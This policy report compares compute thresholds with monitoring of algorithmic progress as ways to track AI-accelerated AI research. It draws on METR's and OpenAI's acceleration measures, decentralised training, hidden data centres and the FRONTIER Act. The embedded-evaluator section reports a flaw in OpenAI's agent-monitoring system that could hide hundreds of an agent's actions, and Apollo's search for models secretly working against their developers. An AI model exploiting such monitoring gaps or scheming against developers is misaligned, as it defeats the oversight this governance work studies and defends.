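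The index does not measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35-fold. Claude might also help people with the other 74%, which the index would miss because Claude does not lead that work. The true speed-up could be higher or lower than 1.35-fold.

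#### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The speed-up is the yearly rise in that score since October 2025 divided by the yearly rise before then. It was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

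Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A government that watched only Anthropic's compute could therefore have missed it. This is the best evidence so far that measures of progress can provide a warning that compute-threshold monitoring cannot.

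The size of the speed-up is less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. According to Infobae, METR warns that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

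Measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model gave a figure of about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Anyone relying only on released models would have seen less acceleration.

Staff estimates are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Experiments still take time to run, however quickly someone writes the code.

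KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. The larger obstacle to trusting METR's estimate is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. A government could avoid this problem by receiving the evidence confidentially.

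#### When does a speed-up cross a threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November it updated the prospectus to say that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic based this decision on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

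In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a law that used such a threshold would have to specify which of these it applied to.

Reviewers may also disagree with the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If this is the same threshold, Anthropic may have announced the crossing almost four months late. KSL also quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall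 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

#### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks without help, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November report, gives these estimates:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
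| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching runs and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. An average success rate can therefore hide the weakness that limits the whole research process.

The averages can also change when the agents do not. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If staff give them equal numbers of each, the success rate is 50%. If staff then give them three easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 65% with no improvement in the agents. Staff might also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed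 the mix of tasks.

OpenAI also reports how much its staff use agents. Agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, according to the Russian report. The median researcher's agent use in October was worth about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort, and some of the work may be useless. In its first report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it expected overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures.

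One measure of OpenAI's results shows much less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. According to the Russian report, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's figure is only 1.17 times as high. Because the two periods overlap and the versions of the index differ, this ratio can't show how much OpenAI has sped up. A regulator would therefore need to specify one index and one starting period for every developer.

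People also still supply most of the main ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pre-training specialists said they had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A regulator watching for runaway automated R&D would learn more from a change in who supplies the ideas than from another rise in spending on agents.

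OpenAI wants a law that requires AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish much of the same information voluntarily. They would limit legal duties to subjects such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that had shown, without being asked, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research.

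#### Perplexity

Pachocki proposes that developers compare their base models, meaning the models that pre-training produces before any post-training, by perplexity. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss:

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The log-perplexity, or loss, that OpenAI published for its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

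He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would then set another limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no value or date for the first one.

Perplexity's main advantage over compute is that it accounts for better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold may miss the model, but a perplexity limit would not. This is true whether people or AI systems invented the method, and Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Perplexity can also give an earlier warning than tests of a finished model, because developers can predict loss before a run and measure it at every checkpoint.

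However, perplexity doesn't capture progress made after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have treated them as nearly the same, although the later model was far more capable. Such a limit would also encourage developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning.

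Comparing companies is also difficult because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. The loss per token is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 1.00 for one that splits it into 80 longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but a model trained on more code would still do better on a test made of code.

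An outsider could check a perplexity figure by running the base model on the test text, but both are normally secret. A developer that had the text in advance could also train on it and get a misleadingly low loss, so an independent body would need to hold the text and change it from time to time. Some comparison between companies is already possible. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese report, says that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief warned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

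#### How the measures compare

| Measure | Recent value | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Someone with access to Anthropic's work records | A larger share does not mean faster progress |
| Speed-up on a capability index | 1.9-fold at Anthropic | METR had access to the data; the public sees only part of it | Depends on the tests, models and starting period |
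| Success on research tasks | 46% for 2–4 hours, 35% for 4–8 hours | Someone with access to OpenAI's task records | Staff choose which tasks to give the agents |
| Base-model loss | About 0.76 for an OpenAI model | Someone with the base model and the test text | Misses post-training |

The speed-up on a capability index comes closest to what a government wants to know, because it measures improvement in the models rather than how much work researchers do. It also takes the longest to establish, since several models must appear before a change in the trend is clear. Task success and AI's share of the work can change sooner, so they are more useful as reasons to investigate than as triggers for heavy duties.

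### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company, using its systems and talking to its staff. They could check all of these measures and examine models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

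OpenAI had already run a small pilot review, in which METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

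This shows that a few weeks of access can uncover problems a company has missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had somewhat better terms at Anthropic, where it could reveal that the company had removed evidence and say whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. McCandlish says METR's review was separate from Anthropic's promised programme of embedded evaluators.

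On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will make two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after post-training, and Goodfire will study models while they train. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

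That access is substantial, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly might therefore say nothing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

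In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. The terms improve on the summer trial in one respect, because Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will be able to tell whether a finding of no problems came from a thorough or a narrow search.

Evaluators could also check promises to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either the original date or the 14-day wait. An evaluator with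 access to the company's schedules and job logs could confirm both.

Records of chip use could partly confirm the delay, because they would show a large pre-training run. They could not confirm the 14-day wait, because Anthropic exempts safety research from it. That research can use the same model on the same chips, so a count of operations would not distinguish it from use that the wait prohibits.

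## Which approach can detect small developers and secret projects?

Neither approach can reliably detect a small secret project. Compute monitoring can find large training runs, but it misses many of the small experiments that produce new methods. Algorithmic monitoring can follow small developers who publish their work. A government would depend mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find a secret project.

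### What a small cluster can do

Eight H100 chips fit in a single server. At 40% utilisation, in one year they perform

8 × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

That is a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the server would need a century to reach it. Ten thousand H100s reach it in about a month:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

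The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and adds their power use, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

| H100s | Power | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts | 10^23 | 100 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.2 × 10^26 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3 days |

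Eight H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them.

### What researchers can invent with eight chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop better training methods. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. Among them are the Transformer, ways of dividing text into tokens, and ways of spreading training over thousands of chips. He chose these models because they were among the best open-weight models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

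For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including variants trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. For example, the models for the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Eight H100s could do the same work in three and a half hours.

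He used those speeds to find that about half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100-equivalents, meaning hardware as fast as eight H100s. Similarly, 18 of the 36 innovations took 10^21 FLOP or less in total. Nine of those 18 took almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed many chips at once. One method for dividing training across a cluster used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

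The hardware result is less certain than the result for total operations because Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 14 used no more than eight H100-equivalents. Six of the 13 without hardware figures used more than 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s over a year. If all 13 used more than eight H100-equivalents, the share within that limit would be 39%.

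The figure of one half also depends heavily on older innovations. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven used at least 6.6 × 10^22. Barnett found that the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, or ten years on eight H100s.

His totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. The study also excludes post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. However, researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less compute, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping the unpromising ones sooner.

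A compute threshold will therefore miss the invention of many methods, but it may catch the training runs that use them. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Transformer, took about 80,000 times as much compute as the experiments in the original Transformer paper, and would take 33 years on eight H100s. The threshold becomes less effective as training needs less compute. If efficiency improves 10-fold each year, then about 18 months after V3's release, eight H100s could train a model of the same level in one year.

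### Start-ups and academics

A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s appears in a cloud company's billing records, and it could cross the EU's threshold in ten months. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* estimated that most universities have at best a few hundred chips for all their staff. Even if a university devoted 300 H100s to one model for a year, it would reach only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

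Academics are easier to track by their research because they usually want to publish it. Seven of the 36 innovations Barnett studied came from universities. One was FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate how the tokens in a text relate to one another. Its experiments would take about two days on eight H100s, too little computing for compute records to have drawn attention to it. But anyone could read the paper. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI.

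A start-up that publishes nothing is much harder to track. A regulator could require it to register its research, but only after learning that it exists and does relevant work. Scher expects researchers with few resources to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find a completely new approach. A regulator would be most likely to overlook such an approach, since it might need little compute and have no obvious connection to frontier AI.

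### People who modify open-weight models

Modifying an open-weight model takes little compute. The further training in the earlier distillation example used 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in four hours. Such training can also be done without a data centre. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a way to do it on consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. It reports training more than 40 times as fast as uncompressed training over such connections, with results at least as good.

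Compute monitoring would detect almost none of the fine-tuning that others do on a released model. The best time for algorithmic monitoring is before the original developer releases the model, when evaluators can fine-tune it to find out what others could make it do. As with other capability tests, a pass would not prove that the model is safe. After release, a regulator could test modified versions that people share publicly, but would not know about those they keep private.

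### Groups that pool scattered computers

Decentralised training links computers in different places, often with different owners, over the internet. The main difficulty is that the computers must keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with the simplest method would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, because each of the 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

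Newer methods let each computer work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were busy about 94% of the time.

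The table compares three decentralised runs published in 2026, using the parameter formula.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.26% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest by compute. Cruz also claims the record in *Orion-100B*, but his company stopped that run after two days to save money, so the run shows only that the method works on a model of that size.

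Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. Its training used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, and about 1/2,000 of the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks gave as the figure for the leading models. On standard tests it roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to an ordinary model from 2023 or 2024.

It also didn't run on hobbyists' computers. Each participant was expected to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent, and an average of 17 participants contributed at any one time. Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of decentralised training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained in 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards.

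Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. No run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have appeared between March and December 2026, although 20-fold yearly growth would have produced one about nine times as large.

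A decentralised training network could cross a legal threshold without reaching the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A training network of that speed would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 48 days if it worked as efficiently as a data centre. In practice it would need more compute to get the same result, because decentralised training gets less efficient as more computers take part.

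The Hyperdimensional essay argued that decentralised training could defeat compute thresholds, since no single data centre would host the whole run. Two years later, no known decentralised run has come close to 10^25 FLOP, but to detect one, a government would still have to combine the records of many providers, and home computers would not appear in any of them.

Open projects are much easier to detect by other means, because they have to recruit participants and explain how to join. The organisers of Covenant-72B coordinated it through a public blockchain, and participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider. The organisers also published the model, so anyone can test it. In the Pluralis run, one central program admitted every participant, so a regulator could question the organisation running it.

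It is less clear who would have the legal duties. No participant in Pluralis-8B held the complete model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes another arrangement, a 70-day contest in which independent participants repeatedly improved the current best version. Such a model could in principle cross a threshold even if no single participant did, and California's law applies to developers according to the compute they use themselves.

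### States with hidden data centres

A state could build an undeclared data centre and train a model there. The data centre would need about 16,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in six months and about 160,000 to perform 10^27, a difference that affects every method of detection.

The smaller project would draw about 22 megawatts of power and the larger about 220. The biggest AI sites use more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares planned sites of 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts with aluminium smelters, which are among the most power-hungry facilities in the world. Anyone with access to the grid's records could easily spot a new demand for 220 megawatts, but a foreign government might not have that access. Factories also use 22 megawatts, so that figure alone would not identify an AI project.

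Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside a building or what they compute. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and banned interference with that monitoring. Those treaties mostly dealt with missiles, submarines and bombers, whereas a secret AI data centre may look much like one that stores company files. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls single large data centres easily detectable, but notes that companies may spread training over several sites. For a very large run, each site would still be large. In Epoch AI's example, a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites needs more than 800 megawatts at each.

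**Chip accounts.** Inspectors could compare the number of chips manufactured with the number they can locate. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. An inventory that covered 99% of them would leave 157,000 missing, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. Most of these would probably be broken or belong to many owners, so a gap of this size would be a reason to investigate rather than evidence of a secret project. The comparison is weakest for a state that makes its own chips, because it also controls the production records.

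**Whistleblowers.** Someone inside a project can reveal its purpose, which power records and satellite images cannot. The chance that at least one person reports it is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

where n is the number of people who know and p is each person's chance of reporting it in a year. If 500 people know and p is 1%, the chance is over 99%. If p is 0.1%, it is 39%. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely where a state threatens their families.

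Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on a US programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign state is unlikely to pay a penalty, so the rewards would need another source of funding.

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, trace payments for chips, recruit informants and watch where known AI researchers go to work. With legal authority, inspectors could also interview researchers and search their computers, which often contain records of experiments. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways to find covert projects, but says AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only physically noticeable inputs.

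Intelligence can also be wrong. Scher cites a 2004 British review for methods of detecting secret weapons programmes. The British government ordered that review after searches in Iraq failed to find the weapons its agencies had reported. An accusation about a secret data centre would need several independent kinds of evidence.

These methods work best for detecting large projects. A state could do much of its research on a few chips. Barnett infers from his study that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough chips for such experiments. A foreign government might learn of the results only when the state released a model much better than its known chips and methods could explain.

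### What each approach could see

| Actor | Likely compute | Compute monitoring | Algorithmic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and academics | Up to about 10^25 FLOP a year with 1,000 H100s | Large cloud rentals, but not small experiments | Published research and released models |
| People who modify open-weight models | About 5 × 10^19 FLOP in the example above | Almost nothing | The original model before release, and modified versions that people share |
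| Groups that pool computers | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the largest known run | Parts of the run, but the total only if someone combines the records | Recruitment, papers and published models |
| States with hidden data centres | 10^26 FLOP or more for a large run | Power use, construction and missing chips, if the site is large | Little without an informant, unless the state releases a model |

### Could a government watch the researchers instead?

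Frontier AI research requires rare skills, so a government might find secret projects by tracking researchers rather than chips. Scher's estimates of the relevant population range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and he considers tens of thousands reasonable. If a hundred of these researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing at about the same time, an intelligence agency might notice.

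In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A lack of publications is less informative in AI, because many companies already keep their best methods secret.

The small number of researchers is most useful for detecting an ambitious secret project, which would need people who know how to train large models. It is less useful for detecting individual inventions, as the university work on Barnett's list shows. Tracking tens of thousands of people would also seriously intrude on their privacy, since nearly all of them would be doing lawful work.

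Automated AI R&D would weaken this approach because a project could replace many of its staff with copies of a model. A state with 1,000 undeclared H100s, which would draw only 1.4 megawatts, could run a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. At 10% of their peak speed, the chips would produce about 1.3 million tokens a second. That is enough for roughly 27,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, which is similar to Scher's estimate of the number of human researchers.

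V3 is not capable of frontier research, and the agents would still need chips for their experiments. If large experiments are essential, a small hidden cluster would still seriously limit the research. People still supply most of the main ideas at OpenAI. But if AI systems come to supply the ideas too, Scher expects most such research to need only compute.

Fewer staff would also mean fewer potential whistleblowers. If 50 people knew about a project instead of 500, and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from over 99% to 39%. A secret project would still need a capable model to do the research. Protecting these models' parameters from theft would therefore make secret projects harder to start, although Scher doubts that companies can keep out a determined state.

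### Do dangerous capabilities reach large developers first?

Large developers will probably reach dangerous capabilities first in most cases, as Pilz and colleagues expected, and smaller developers will then catch up as the required compute falls. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a group with only the compute used to train Covenant-72B could reproduce it after 2.3 years at a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency, or after 4.9 years at a 3-fold gain.

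The delay for pooled computers currently seems fairly long. Covenant-72B came out 32 months after Llama 2 70B, which it roughly matches, and Llama 2 was not the most capable model of 2023.

Open-weight models can shorten the delay much more than better algorithms can. Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its capabilities at once.

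Large developers may also have no lead in some specialised fields. Training a biological model can take about 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in a year, and a university with unusually good data might build one before any AI company does.

A government can use the delay to prepare only if it learns about the capability early. If a start-up needs a year to catch up and the leading developer uses its model internally for four months before telling anyone, the government has eight months left.

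## How can compute thresholds and algorithmic monitoring be combined?

A government can use training compute, or the money a company spends on AI, to decide which companies to examine, and then use tests, code and documents to find out what they are doing. More ambitious proposals would require companies to explain the purpose of each job run on their chips, or would limit both chips and research by treaty. The table compares these four designs, which can overlap. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines a compute threshold with criteria for company size.

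| Design | Trigger | Information collected | Who checks it | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold as a filter | A model's training compute | Test results, risk assessments, documents on methods | A regulator | Compute totals don't show what a model can do | Capable models trained with less compute |
| Company trigger | AI spending or revenue | Risks from all the company's work, including internal use | Independent auditors | Small but capable models made by large developers | Small companies and secret projects |
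| Accounting by purpose | None for each model; covered companies report regularly | What all of a company's chips were used for | Auditors with access to code and logs | Experiments and AI researchers, which training totals leave out | Disputed labels and chips missing from the logs |
| Treaty on chips and research | Large training runs, clusters of chips and restricted research | Chip locations, training code, research activity | International inspectors | Developers who move to a country with weaker rules | Small hidden clusters |

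### A compute threshold as a filter

EU law comes closest to this design. The AI Office uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold to identify which models to examine, and it can then demand documents and tests to assess how much risk they pose.

This works only if training compute identifies the right models, but Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that the era of progress through pre-training is ending. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP.

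Pre-training at OpenAI has since begun to improve again, so it was too early to say the pre-training era was over. McCandlish's account of the 2026 Claude models is now better evidence for the same objection.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list cases in which it is unclear how much compute to count, such as when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or when a model keeps learning after release. Their hardest case involves automated research, where a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP discovers a better design and its developer uses that design to train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP. If the new model is covered because a covered model invented its design, every later model that uses the design might be covered too. Otherwise, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses the new model. States could answer such questions differently, and developers could arrange their compute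 accounts to stay just below the threshold.

One response is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to give this task to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one triggers legal duties.

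The EU's combination is a better response because its threshold applies regardless of what the developer finds, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model if it learns of one.

### A trigger based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology, and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods.

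They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because it can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight by running its business badly. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Much of the danger from an AI company could also come from something other than a single model. A foreign spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might own a highly capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot, and the two could be dangerous together. It might also run together hundreds of small models, each trained with too little compute to reach a threshold.

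A spending trigger would cover Anthropic no matter how little compute it used for its 2026 models. It would also make algorithmic monitoring easier to organise, because a regulator could identify the company from its accounts and then ask about all of its methods, data and internal systems.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The July version had three levels of duty, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

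| Level | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; report risks from internal use |
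| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Give a licensed verification organisation continuous access to unredacted records |

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would let stronger state laws stand, an arrangement called floor preemption. The full text of the new version was not public as of 29 November, so the figures in the table may have changed.

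In the July version, the size tests only add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. The hypothetical laboratory from the earlier comparison has no revenue and spends $2 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it straight away. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have only the basic duties after training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, because it lacks the revenue to count as large. It would have no duties if its best model used 5 × 10^25 operations.

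New models also require reports only if they are above 10^26. If McCandlish is right, Anthropic could release most of its 2026 models without a report, even if another of its models placed the company at the highest level.

The power to stop a model depends on evidence about the model as well as on its compute. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. This power, too, covers only models above the compute threshold.

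thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, relays an early complaint that the regulator could move the thresholds and so threaten open-weight models. But the July summary only allows the responsible official to increase them. This would protect small developers, but it is the wrong direction for keeping up with better algorithms.

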